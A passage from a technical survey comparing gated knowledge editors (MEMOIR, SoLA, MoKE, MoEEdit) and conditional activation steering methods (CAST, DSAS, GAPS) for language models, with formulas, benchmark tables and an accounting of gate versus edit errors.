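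MEMOIR stores the mask of every edited prompt. For a new query, it finds the stored mask that shares the most marks with the query's mask and computes R, the fraction of the 4,096 marks they share. If R is at least 0.4, MEMOIR reads the memory through the stored mask, so a rewording reaches exactly the columns that the edit wrote to. If R is lower, the memory stays off. The cut-off is fairly close to chance, since two random masks would share about 29% of their marks (4,096 divided by 14,336).

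The layers that produce the mask come before the memory and never change, so a prompt has the same mask after 10,000 edits as before the first. An experimenter could retrain Wₘ from scratch without changing any gate decision, whereas in WISE any change to W′ also changes the gate.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed the matching step from MEMOIR after 1,000 zsRE edits, so that every query read the memory through its own mask and nothing could turn the memory off. Reliability stayed at 0.94, as expected, because an edited prompt's own mask is the stored one. Generality fell from 0.85 to 0.77 because reworded prompts now selected slightly wrong sets of columns. Locality fell from 1.00 to 0.68, which shows that storing edits in sparse subsets was not enough to protect unrelated questions without the matching step.

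The team then increased the number of edits to 15,000, nearly all that zsRE contains. The table below shows reliability, generality and locality on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Editor | 1,000 edits | 7,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | 0.94 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.98 |
| WISE | 0.66 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.31 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
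| AlphaEdit | 0.84 / 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 |

WISE did about as badly on the edited prompts as on their rewordings, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain its low scores. Either later edits had overwritten earlier ones or the gate no longer opened for them. The comparison may slightly understate WISE's performance, because the MEMOIR paper cut training for both methods from 70 steps per edit to 30 on this model. On Llama-2-7B, where WISE's scores come from its developers, its reliability after 1,000 edits was still lower, at 0.77 against MEMOIR's 0.97.

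MEMOIR's sparse subsets overlap substantially. Each edit writes to 29% of the columns, so after 15,000 edits, nearly 4,300 have written to the average column. MEMOIR still recalls 87% of the edits, so the overlapping changes mostly don't cancel out. The small loss of locality may come from the gate, since an unrelated question is more likely to match a mask by accident when there are 15,000 of them.

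The locality scores near 1.00 come from an easy test. In one sample item, the edit concerns which network aired the television programme *Faszination Wissen*, and the out-of-scope question is when the English version of *Dragon Ball Super* comes out. A gate that rejects this question may still fail to reject a near negative, such as who presented *Faszination Wissen*.

### One adapter for each edit

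Giving every edit its own weights avoids overwriting altogether, but it requires more storage and makes routing harder. Two earlier editors instead share weights among edits. MELO groups edits into clusters by their activations and gives each cluster a LoRA module, while *ELDER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a router that mixes modules from a fixed pool. ELDER turns its modules off when the router selects a combination too unlike those stored for past edits.

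Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, argue that both designs work less well because they keep changing parts that old edits rely on. When MELO adds an edit to a cluster, the cluster's centre moves, and an older edit may then be closest to a different centre. They varied MELO's cluster radius on SCOTUS, a set of US Supreme Court documents that a model must sort by topic. Runs with more centre updates retrieved the wrong module more often and scored lower on both edited and unedited documents. The radius also changes the number of clusters, so the movement of the centres may not explain all of the decline.

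Their own editor, SoLA, never updates a module or a key after training it. Each edit gets a new LoRA module. The key is the last token's activation for the edited input, as in GRACE. When a query arrives, SoLA takes its last-token activation q at the first edited layer and finds the nearest key:

use the module of the nearest key kⱼ if dist(q, kⱼ) < 0.01, and the base weights otherwise

SoLA usually edits several layers, but it makes this decision only once, at the first edited layer. The later edited layers use the result to either switch on their part of the same module or stay off.

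Luo and colleagues had several reasons to drop the auxiliary router, a separate network outside the edited layers that decides whether to use an adapter. The router adds computation and has to be trained. If training continues as edits arrive, its decisions about old edits can change. An engineer can remove an edit by deleting its key, but can't easily remove one from a network that has learned to choose among all of them. Deciding once also keeps the layers consistent. If each layer matched keys separately, the module's effect at the first layer would change the activations that the next layer compares, and the two layers might get different results.

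To show that deleting a key reverses its edit, Luo and colleagues edited a model to answer that the star Nu Cancri lies in the constellation Cancer. The unedited model had answered "Hydra", and the model gave that answer again after they deleted the key. Three other deletions also restored the old answers, and an edit whose key they kept still worked. They describe their editor as the first with reversible edits. That claim seems too strong, since deleting an entry from GRACE's codebook would also restore the model's original activations near that key, although one GRACE entry may serve several edits.

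With BERT on SCOTUS, SoLA scored 0.97 on edited documents and 0.95 on unedited ones, compared with 0.96 and 0.92 for MELO and 0.89 and 0.86 for ELDER. On zsRE, it led MELO by only 0.01 on each measure. The main results don't score rewordings separately, which matters because the gate's threshold is so tight. Luo and colleagues plot five questions with their rewordings, and each pair lies close together in the plot. But they used t-SNE, which does not preserve distances, so the plot can't show whether a rewording falls within 0.01 of its key.

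One of their ablations varies the rank of the LoRA modules, which affects how much each module can learn but doesn't affect the keys, so the edit changes and the gate does not. Raising the rank from 4 to 10 cut accuracy on edited documents from 0.95 to 0.71, which they attribute to overfitting. Accuracy on unedited documents hardly changed (0.97 and 0.96), presumably because the gate rarely opened for them.

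### Training a router to keep related facts together

A mixture-of-experts editor is a middle ground between storing all edits in one shared memory and giving each edit its own module. It has a few experts, each holding many facts, and a trained router that must send a reworded question to the expert trained on the original.

Wang and Li (2024), in *MEMoE*, add a few experts beside the feed-forward network of a single layer. For each token x, the layer computes

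h = W₀x + λ Σₑ Gₑ Wₑ x

where W₀ stands for the frozen original weights, Wₑ is expert e, and λ sets how much the experts count. The weights Gₑ come from a softmax, which turns the router's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and all but the largest then become zero. The router would normally see only the token. MEMoE also gives it the embedding of a named entity in the question, which Wang and Li call a knowledge anchor. "Who is the president of the United States?" and "Who currently holds the position of the U.S. presidency?" differ in most of their words, but their anchors are close in meaning, and that should lead the router to the same expert.

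Wang and Li sorted zsRE into five clusters of similar facts and made 50 edits at a time. They measured consistency, the rate at which a rewording went to the expert that had handled the original. With ten edits from each cluster, consistency was 74% and generality was 88%. With all 50 edits from one cluster, consistency was 85% and generality was 95%. Reliability and locality did not change. They also inspected the failures and attributed the errors on rewordings to wrong routing.

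That is probably part of the explanation, but generality was higher than consistency in every condition, so an input could go to a different expert and still get the right answer. Edits from one cluster may also be easier to learn together. Using only the top expert worked better than using two, three or a weighted blend of all, and consistency fell as the number of experts rose, which gives some further support to their view.

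MEMoE has a router but no gate, so every token of every input receives some expert's output. Locality was still 100% after batches of 30 edits, probably because what the experts added for unrelated questions was too small to change the answers. Wang and Li instead credit the design, which freezes the original weights and adds the experts alongside them. But frozen weights can't guarantee unchanged answers if the layer always adds something to their output.

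MEMoE also performs worse when edits arrive over time. When Llama-2-7B learned 1,000 zsRE edits in one batch, reliability was 99% and generality 76%. When it learned the same number in batches of ten, these fell to 70% and 43%, with the largest drop for the earliest edits. Wang and Li call this forgetting, but both the experts and the router keep training as batches arrive, and the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

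Routing matters even more when the same fact changes repeatedly. Suppose an editor stored "Keir Starmer" as prime minister in one expert in 2024 and "Andy Burnham" in another in 2026. Both experts now respond strongly to the question, and if the router picks the older one, the user gets the outdated answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Lifelong Editing via Mixture of Knowledge Experts*, built MoKE for this case. It extends WISE's side memories with a rule for deciding where each new edit goes:

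Sᵢ = [Actᵢ(x_edit) − Actᵢ(x_irr)] / Actᵢ(x_edit)

Actᵢ is the strength of the activation inside expert i. A high score suggests that the expert has already learned something about the question, so MoKE updates the expert with the highest score, overwriting its old answer. If no score passes a threshold, MoKE treats the fact as new and assigns it to a random expert. It then trains a small classifier, the projection router, to predict the chosen expert from the question.

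MoKE separates the choice of edit from the decision to apply one. When the model answers a query, the projection router picks an expert, and a check based on WISE's Δ determines whether to use any expert at all.

Cheng and colleagues tested it on 125 zsRE questions, giving each question eight successive answers and counting only the latest as correct. They compared several ways of assigning edits to experts during training.

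| Assignment of edits | Routing accuracy | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In rotation | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| At random | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| By activation | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| By activation, with memory loss | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The memory loss penalises an expert for responding strongly to an edit stored in another expert. Reliability and generality rise with routing accuracy throughout the table. Locality doesn't change, as one would expect if a separate check protects unrelated questions. The table doesn't isolate the router's effect, though, because each way of assigning edits also changes what the experts learn.

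A second comparison tests routing more directly, since it varies how MoKE picks an expert when it answers. Picking the expert with the strongest activation gave a reliability of 0.88, the projection router alone gave 0.85, and a weighted sum of the two gave 0.95. When each question had only one answer, the three scores were 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85. A better choice of expert therefore helped more when several experts could have held an answer to the same question. Cheng and colleagues also report that activation scores become less distinct as edits accumulate, which leads to more routing errors.

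### Models that already contain routers

The routers described so far belong to the editors, but many recent language models have routers of their own. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds many feed-forward experts and a router picks a few for each token, which lets the model store more without computing more. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. Its routers learned during the model's original training which experts should process which tokens, not whether an edit applies.

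Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, show that editing an expert disturbs these routers. Each router compares its input u with a learned vector for every expert, and the experts with the highest scores process the token. If an edit in an earlier layer shifts u by δu, the scores shift by

δs = Eᵀ δu

where the columns of E are the experts' vectors. When the eighth and ninth experts have nearly equal scores, a small shift is enough to swap them. The token then passes through a different expert, and the altered output goes on to the next router.

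Gu and colleagues measure the drift with *routing similarity*. For one token at one layer, let S_pre be the set of experts that the router chose before the edit and S_post the set it chose afterwards. Then

RS = |S_pre ∩ S_post| / |S_pre ∪ S_post|

which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. If one of the eight experts changes, RS is 7/9, or 78%. If four change, it is 4/12, or 33%.

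They made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B and changed no layer above the seventh. They then measured routing in layers 11 to 40 on the edited facts and an equal number of unedited facts. The table gives the range over three bands of ten layers. Its last column is specificity (locality) from their main accuracy test, which may have used different layers. The unedited model's specificity was 84.

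| Method | RS on edited facts (%) | RS on untouched facts (%) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24–30 | 25–31 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change | 47–54 | 49–53 | 71 |
| AdaLoRA | 17–27 | 16–27 | 48 |
| UnKE | 44–52 | 42–50 | 48 |
| MoEEdit | 87–90 | 87–90 | 81 |

All but the last were designed for models without experts. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA, and UnKE is an editor for longer passages. An RS of 25% means that about five of the eight experts changed in unedited layers. Routing drifted as much on the untouched facts as on the edited ones, so the drift did not depend on the scope of the edits.

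MoEEdit limits the drift by restricting each expert's update. It collects the expert's activations for a set of facts to preserve, then projects the update onto the directions in which those activations are near zero, as AlphaEdit does for ordinary models. The edited expert then gives almost the same output as before on the preserved facts, so later routers receive almost the same input. Without this projection, RS fell to about 73%, which is still well above the other methods, so the projection explains only part of MoEEdit's advantage.

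It is less clear how much of the lost specificity comes from routing. UnKE and size-limited fine-tuning had about the same routing similarity, yet their specificity differed by 23 points. The edited experts can also damage an answer directly, regardless of what the later routers do. One could measure how much routing contributes by forcing the edited model to use the experts it chose before the edit and counting how many answers recover.

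Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, tested MoEEdit on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. MoEEdit again had the best specificity, 78 compared with 52 for UnKE. Their own editor, MoTE, computed the weight changes for 1,000 edits about six times faster than MoEEdit. Its specificity was 75, but its generality was ten points lower than MoEEdit's.

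Routing drift makes it harder to separate the gate from the edit. In a mixture-of-experts model, the routers after the edited layer act on h′, which already includes the edit. If an experimenter keeps an editor's gate fixed and swaps one edit for another, the model may also send the token to different experts in later layers, in which case the change in the answer reflects both the new edit and the new routing. A hard gate limits this drift to the inputs on which it fires. In WISE, the gate itself depends on the edit, because changing the edit weights changes the gate. MEMOIR and SoLA avoid that dependence by gating on activations that no edit has changed, but the edit can still affect a mixture-of-experts model's own routers in later layers.

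## How does conditional activation steering decide when to act?

The editors described so far mostly add or change facts, and many of their edits have different effects on different questions. Activation steering usually changes a general behavior, such as how readily a model refuses requests, and often uses a single fixed vector. When the vector is the same for every input, selectivity depends almost entirely on the gate that determines when to apply it.

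### How a steering vector is built and what it disturbs

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, made a refusal vector from 100 everyday instructions and 100 pairs of response openings, with one opening in each pair beginning a refusal and the other a compliant answer. For example, the model would read "Explain dark matter" followed by "Sorry I can't" in one text and by "Sure! Let me" in the other. They averaged the activations over the opening words of each response. Both texts contain the same instruction, so the difference between the averages should reflect refusal and have little to do with the instruction's topic.

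Lee and colleagues subtract the mean of all the activations and use the first principal component, the direction along which the centred points vary most, instead of the difference between the two groups' means. If refusing versus complying is the largest source of variation, this direction runs from one group to the other. Ordinary steering adds this vector v to the activations at every token, at strength α.

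A steering vector that is always on also affects prompts it wasn't meant for. With the refusal vector always on, the small chat model Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused 96.4% of harmless prompts, and it wouldn't name two countries that use the euro.

The vector can also damage text unrelated to the behaviour. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) steered a model away from bananas, and a fairy tale that opened with "Once upon a time" turned into remarks about computer code. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language while it answered ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, from 23.0 to 41.2.

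Attention may explain part of the damage. To draw on earlier text, a transformer compares a query vector with a key vector for each earlier token, and tokens with higher scores get more attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering vectors that researchers add to the queries. If r is the vector, λ its strength and kⱼ the key of token j, that token's score changes by

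λ (r · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the key. The change differs from token to token, so attention moves between them. On maths and reasoning tasks, it often moved away from the few tokens that had received most of it, and more so at higher strengths. A vector in the residual stream alters the queries too, along with much else, so it probably has a similar effect. (The researchers' remedy removes the harmful part of the vector and needs no gate.)

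Steering one behaviour can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these side effects among 67 behaviours in three models and found them widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards behaviour A could strengthen behaviour B, while steering towards B weakened A. The similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects, so a developer can't reliably predict them by comparing vectors. A gate limits the side effects to the inputs on which it activates steering, but doesn't reduce them on those inputs.

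### CAST: a condition vector and a threshold

Lee and colleagues call their method conditional activation steering, or CAST. It adds a second vector, the *condition vector* c, to the refusal vector, which they call the *behaviour vector*. They obtain c in the same way but from whole prompts, 4,050 harmful and as many harmless, averaging the activations over all of a prompt's tokens. The rule is

h′ = h + f(s) · αv, where s = sim(h, proj_c h)

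Here proj_c h = (c · h / c · c) c is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity. The function f is 1 if s exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The layer used to check the condition can differ from the layers that receive the behaviour vector.

The similarity simplifies to |c · h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖), so an activation pointing along c gets the same score as one pointing the opposite way. In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through tanh, which compresses large values but doesn't restore the sign of c · h. They subtract the overall mean when they extract c but not when they apply the test, so harmful prompts may score either higher or lower than harmless ones, depending on where that mean lies. This probably helps explain why the direction of the comparison needs tuning. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the gate fires when the similarity at layer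 7 is *below* 0.048.

A grid search picks the layer, threshold and direction with the best F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful prompts on which the gate fires). The thresholds don't carry over between models. Useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

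Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts refused, first for harmful prompts and then for harmless ones.

| Model | No steering | Always steered | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
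| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the gate's errors. On Hermes 2 Pro, constant steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 98.0%, and CAST achieved about 81% of that rise. If the prompts that the gate missed were typical, it fired on about 81% of the harmful prompts and, by the same calculation, about 1.5% of the harmless ones. On Danube 3, the vector was also weak, since the model refused only 77.1% of the harmful prompts even when every prompt was steered.

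The harmless test prompts were an easy test, however. They came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, few of which would resemble a harmful request. Alpaca also supplied the harmless training prompts. The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on the benchmark that supplied the harmful test prompts, so those two sets were also similar.

A developer can change CAST's gate without changing the refusal vector. Joining two conditions with "or" makes the model refuse both hate speech and legal questions. Reversing the comparison makes it refuse everything *except* one category, such as health advice. Lee and colleagues found that reversal generally worked better for categories whose prompts differed more in meaning from the rest. For example, it worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions.

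The use of two vectors also has support from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the means of two groups and Σ is the covariance within the groups. When λ is very large, w is just the mean difference. When λ is small, w gives less weight to directions in which members of the same group vary a lot. Suppose that two groups differ by 1 unit on each of two axes, with a variance of 1 on the first axis and 9 on the second. The mean difference is (1, 1), but at λ = 0 the formula gives (1, 1/9), because the second axis is noisy and so less use for telling the groups apart.

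In three models, the directions that best detected truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect for the same disturbance to unrelated text. For sentiment, it worked about as well as the mean difference. CAST finds both of its vectors with principal components, which don't correct for noise within a group, so finding the condition vector another way might improve its gate.

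### DSAS: steering in proportion to a probe's output

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a number between 0 and 1 for every token at every steered layer. Their method, DSAS, can be combined with any steering rule T:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

This equals h + g(h) · (T(h) − h), which is the common form for gated edits with e = T(h) − h. The gate is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations:

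g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = θ · h + b

The probes were trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic, the training used activations averaged over each sentence. The probes then scored tokens one at a time. On 600 new comments, with activations averaged in the same way, the probes were right 76–80% of the time.

To compare methods with similar side effects, the researchers set each method's strength to the value that gave the least toxic output while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives output toxicity in per cent.

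| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| Mean difference, always on | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Mean difference with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |

The last two rows use the same vector, so the improvement comes from the gate and the higher steering strength it allows. CAST's row is harder to interpret because CAST also used a different vector and steered different layers. On Gemma 2, it did much worse than steering every prompt. Its gate seldom fired there, and strengthening the vector has no effect on prompts where the gate doesn't fire.

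### Hard, soft and thresholded gates

DSAS's gate uses a sigmoid, a curve that gets close to 0 but never reaches it, so every token receives some steering. In the example below, the scores z are invented and a full-strength edit shifts the activation by 10 units. The thresholded gate uses the sigmoid when z is above 0 and applies no steering otherwise.

| Token from | z | Hard gate | Soft gate | Thresholded soft gate |
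|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | −3 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| A heated but clean argument | −0.5 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| A mild insult | 0.5 | 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| A slur | 3 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The recipe gets about 5% of a full dose at every token and every steered layer. DSAS tends to work best at strengths above 1, and doubling the strength doubles this unwanted dose. The heated argument gets more than a third of a full dose, although the probe gives it a less than 50% probability of being toxic. A hard gate doesn't edit the recipe or the argument, but it gives the mild insult the same dose as the slur, and near the threshold a tiny change in z switches the whole edit on or off.

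The leak is worst when the probe has learned nothing, because it then outputs about 0.5 for every input. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added noise to the training activations, DSAS came to behave like ungated steering at half strength. They regard this as a safe fallback because it does no worse than the method it wraps, but it isn't selective. DSAS can also skip layers whose probes are inaccurate, or multiply the gate by max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the probe's accuracy. That factor is 0 for a probe that guesses and 0.5 for one that is right 75% of the time. But it reduces the leak and the wanted steering by the same proportion, so at any one layer the ratio of the recipe's steering to the slur's stays the same.

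A second version of DSAS trains the gate and the edit together and can use max(0, z) as the gate, which is exactly 0 below the boundary and rises continuously above it. Training requires examples that should stay unchanged. Without a penalty for altering them, the learned gates moved close to 1 for every input, because the training objective did not reward leaving inputs unchanged. With the penalty, the max(0, z) version kept MMLU accuracy about half a point higher than the sigmoid versions on all three models. Less leakage should have this effect, but the difference is small and the versions also removed different amounts of toxicity.

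### GAPS: a gate for each dimension

CAST and DSAS either add or scale the whole vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also choose which of the activation's dimensions to change. Gemma-3 4B has 2,560 of them at each layer. The rule is

h′ = h + α g(h) · (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

where g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, ⊙ is again entry-by-entry multiplication, and the two masks m_sep and m_post contain only ones and zeros.

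The *separability mask*, m_sep, keeps a dimension only if its values differ reliably between, say, toxic and non-toxic examples. For each dimension, Fereidouni and colleagues compute the AUROC and require it to differ from 0.5 by more than 7σ₀, where

σ₀ = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce with n₁ and n₂ examples. With 700 examples of each kind, a dimension must have an AUROC below about 0.39 or above 0.61. They compute this mask once, before the model runs.

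The *posterior mask*, m_post, changes with every token. For each dimension, Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to the toxic examples and another to the non-toxic ones, and the mask is 1 when the current value is more probable under the toxic curve. If the curves are centred on 2 and 0 with the same width, a value of 1.4 is steered but a value of 0.6 isn't. The mask assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally likely in advance, which they list as a limitation. If only 1% of text were toxic, the toxic curve would have to be 99 times higher before toxicity became more probable, so a mask that accounted for this would be 1 far less often.

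The edit is multiplied by both masks, so it changes only the dimensions where both are 1. For example, if the edit vector is v = (−2, −1.5, 0.3), the separability mask is (1, 1, 0) and the posterior mask is (1, 0, 1), then the product of the masks is (1, 0, 0) and the edit becomes (−2, 0, 0). The second dimension is unchanged because it can carry the concept but isn't expressing it now, and the third because it looks toxic but is an unreliable sign of toxicity.

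The scores below are the lowest achieved under the same caps on perplexity and MMLU losses as in the DSAS comparison. Toxicity is the percentage of toxic continuations. Concept removal is how often the model still mentioned a concept such as "football", as a percentage of the unsteered rate.

| Method | Toxicity, Gemma-3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concept removal, Gemma-3 4B | Concept removal, Qwen-3 1.7B |
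|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.66 | 66.78 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.45 | 61.35 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 67.96 | 66.38 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.05 | 59.24 |

At a fixed strength, the masks can only remove parts of the edit. They probably help because a sparser edit does less harm, which allows a higher α within the caps. On its own, the posterior mask did better than the separability mask in seven of the eight comparisons. The researchers chose the cut-off of 7 on the same task and model that gave the 0.48%, so that figure may be slightly too favourable. But cut-offs from 5 to 9 all gave 0.70% or less, so the choice can't explain the gap to DSAS. Unlike the original, the CAST in this table repeats its test at every step of generation.

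A per-dimension gate combines the decision to edit with the choice of what to change. A single number g scales the edit but keeps its direction. The masks also change the direction, so two tokens can receive quite different edits. The separability mask is fixed, so one could multiply it into v in advance. The posterior mask depends on the input, as a gate does, but it also determines the content of the edit. An oracle gate could replace g with one label per input, but replacing the posterior mask would take a correct label for every dimension at every token, which nobody has. For experiments that swap components, it is therefore simplest to count the masks as part of the edit, e(x, h), and only g as the gate.

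*SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for models that handle both images and text, separates the decision to intervene from the intervention even less clearly. One small network generates an edit, and a second takes that edit as input and gives each dimension a weight between 0 and 1. These weights act as the gate, so changing the edit changes the gate, as in WISE.

### Once per prompt or at every token

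CAST checks its condition only during the model's first pass over the prompt. If the gate fires, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step until the answer ends. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST's official code as a baseline, describes the same procedure. *REINS* (2026) also decides once per prompt. It averages the prompt's features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features) and compares the result with a pattern typical of harmful prompts. Its threshold is set to catch as many harmful prompts as possible while opening the gate on no more than a fixed share of harmless ones. A developer can therefore limit misfires directly, which CAST's F1 score doesn't allow.

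A gate of this kind can use the entire request before the model writes anything, and the edit can't interfere with the decision. It suits cases where the prompt contains all the relevant evidence. Sadeghi and Becker used one to make models say "I don't know" more often, steering only the questions that a probe flagged at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, ungated steering replaced 7% of correct answers, mostly with abstentions. The gate cut this to 2% but kept only 65% of the extra abstentions on shaky wrong answers. Steering every question more weakly would also have spared correct answers, but when both methods lost the same share of correct answers, the gate increased abstentions on shaky wrong answers more on all three models: 29 percentage points against 25 on Llama, 25 against 12 on Qwen and 17 against 15 on Gemma.

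A gate that checks only the prompt can't detect anything that first appears in the answer. If a user asks for a dialogue between two rival football fans, the prompt is harmless, but insults may begin 80 tokens into the answer. The gate also can't turn steering off once the risky part has passed.

A token-level gate decides at each token whether to steer, so it has to tell harmful tokens from harmless ones in the same text. On posts in which people had marked the toxic words, DSAS's probes ranked those words above the rest of the same post with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76. That is well above chance, but many harmless words still ranked above toxic ones. A token-level gate also makes many decisions per answer, so even a low error rate affects most answers. If it wrongly steers 1% of tokens, independently, it will do so at least once in 95% of 300-token answers, although each error directly affects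 only one token. A prompt-level gate with the same error rate would wrongly steer only 1% of answers, but it would steer them from beginning to end.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested how much the choice of tokens matters by varying only which tokens received the steering vector, while fixing the vector, its strength and the share of tokens to steer. One gate, CFP, picks the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the desired behaviour. At the smallest shares, it changed behaviour two to three times as much as random choice did. With half of the tokens steered away from toxicity, perplexity was 24.5 for CFP and 30.2 for random choice. Because the gates had to steer roughly the full share of tokens, the test shows where to steer within an answer but gives little evidence about which answers to leave alone.

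CFP looks at one token at a time, so it can't distinguish a brief dip in alignment from a lasting drift. The second gate, CLABS, adds a running average of the misalignment eₜ:

ēₜ = (1 − β) ēₜ₋₁ + β eₜ

The probability of steering a token rises with both its error, eₜ, and the running average of errors, ēₜ. With β = 0.2 and the average starting at 0, a single token with an error of 2 raises ē to 0.4, while five in a row raise it to 1.34. CLABS did better than CFP when few tokens could be steered, and the gap shrank as that limit rose. Steering changes the activations that the gate reads next, so the loop could overshoot and oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues proved that it settles if the gate responds weakly enough, but only for a simplified linear model of how activations respond.

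Reading the model's state during generation doesn't guarantee a better decision. *VERS* (2026) steers a reasoning model to spend fewer tokens doubting its own work. When a probe's score is high, its gate suspends the steering for four consecutive breaks in the reasoning. The gate gave 86.75% accuracy and saved 20.1% of the tokens, while random suspension of about the same length gave 87.75% and saved 29.5%. The gate preserved twice as many useful episodes of doubt, but each time it fired, a whole run of doubt could continue, most of it redundant.

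## How can one tell which component is at fault?

When a gated editor changes an answer it should have left alone, its gate has fired on the wrong input and its edit has altered the answer. A benchmark score records only the altered answer, but simple arithmetic shows when one can trace the error to the gate or to the edit.

### A simple accounting

Suppose that the gate is hard, so it is either on or off. Five averages then describe the system:

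- r, the hit rate, is the share of in-scope inputs on which the gate fires.
- s is the share of those hits on which the edit gives the right answer.
- b is the base model's success on the in-scope inputs that the gate misses.
- f, the misfire rate, is the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the gate fires.
- d, the damage per misfire, is the share of those misfires that change the answer.

Together they give

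in-scope success = r·s + (1 − r)·b

out-of-scope damage = f·d

Both lines are true by definition if one measures s and d on the inputs where the gate fired. They are estimates if the values come from other inputs. For instance, a gate may miss the strangest rewordings, and the edit might have failed on those too, so s measured on the hits could overstate how well the edit would work on the misses.

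If r = 0.95, s = 0.98, b = 0, f = 0.05 and d = 0.6, in-scope success is 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%. Of the 6.9 points lost, 5 come from misses and 1.9 from edits that failed after the gate fired. Out-of-scope damage is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%.

Even with those scores, an editor can damage far more answers than it fixes, because few real queries concern any given edit. Suppose that 1,000 of a million queries are in scope. The gate fires on 950 of those 1,000 and on 5% of the other 999,000. That makes 49,950 misfires, so fewer than 2% of its firings are correct. The editor fixes 931 answers and damages 29,970, or about 32 for every one it fixes. On a test with 1,000 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope questions, the same editor would damage only 30 answers.

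If p is the share of queries in scope, the share of firings that are correct is

p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

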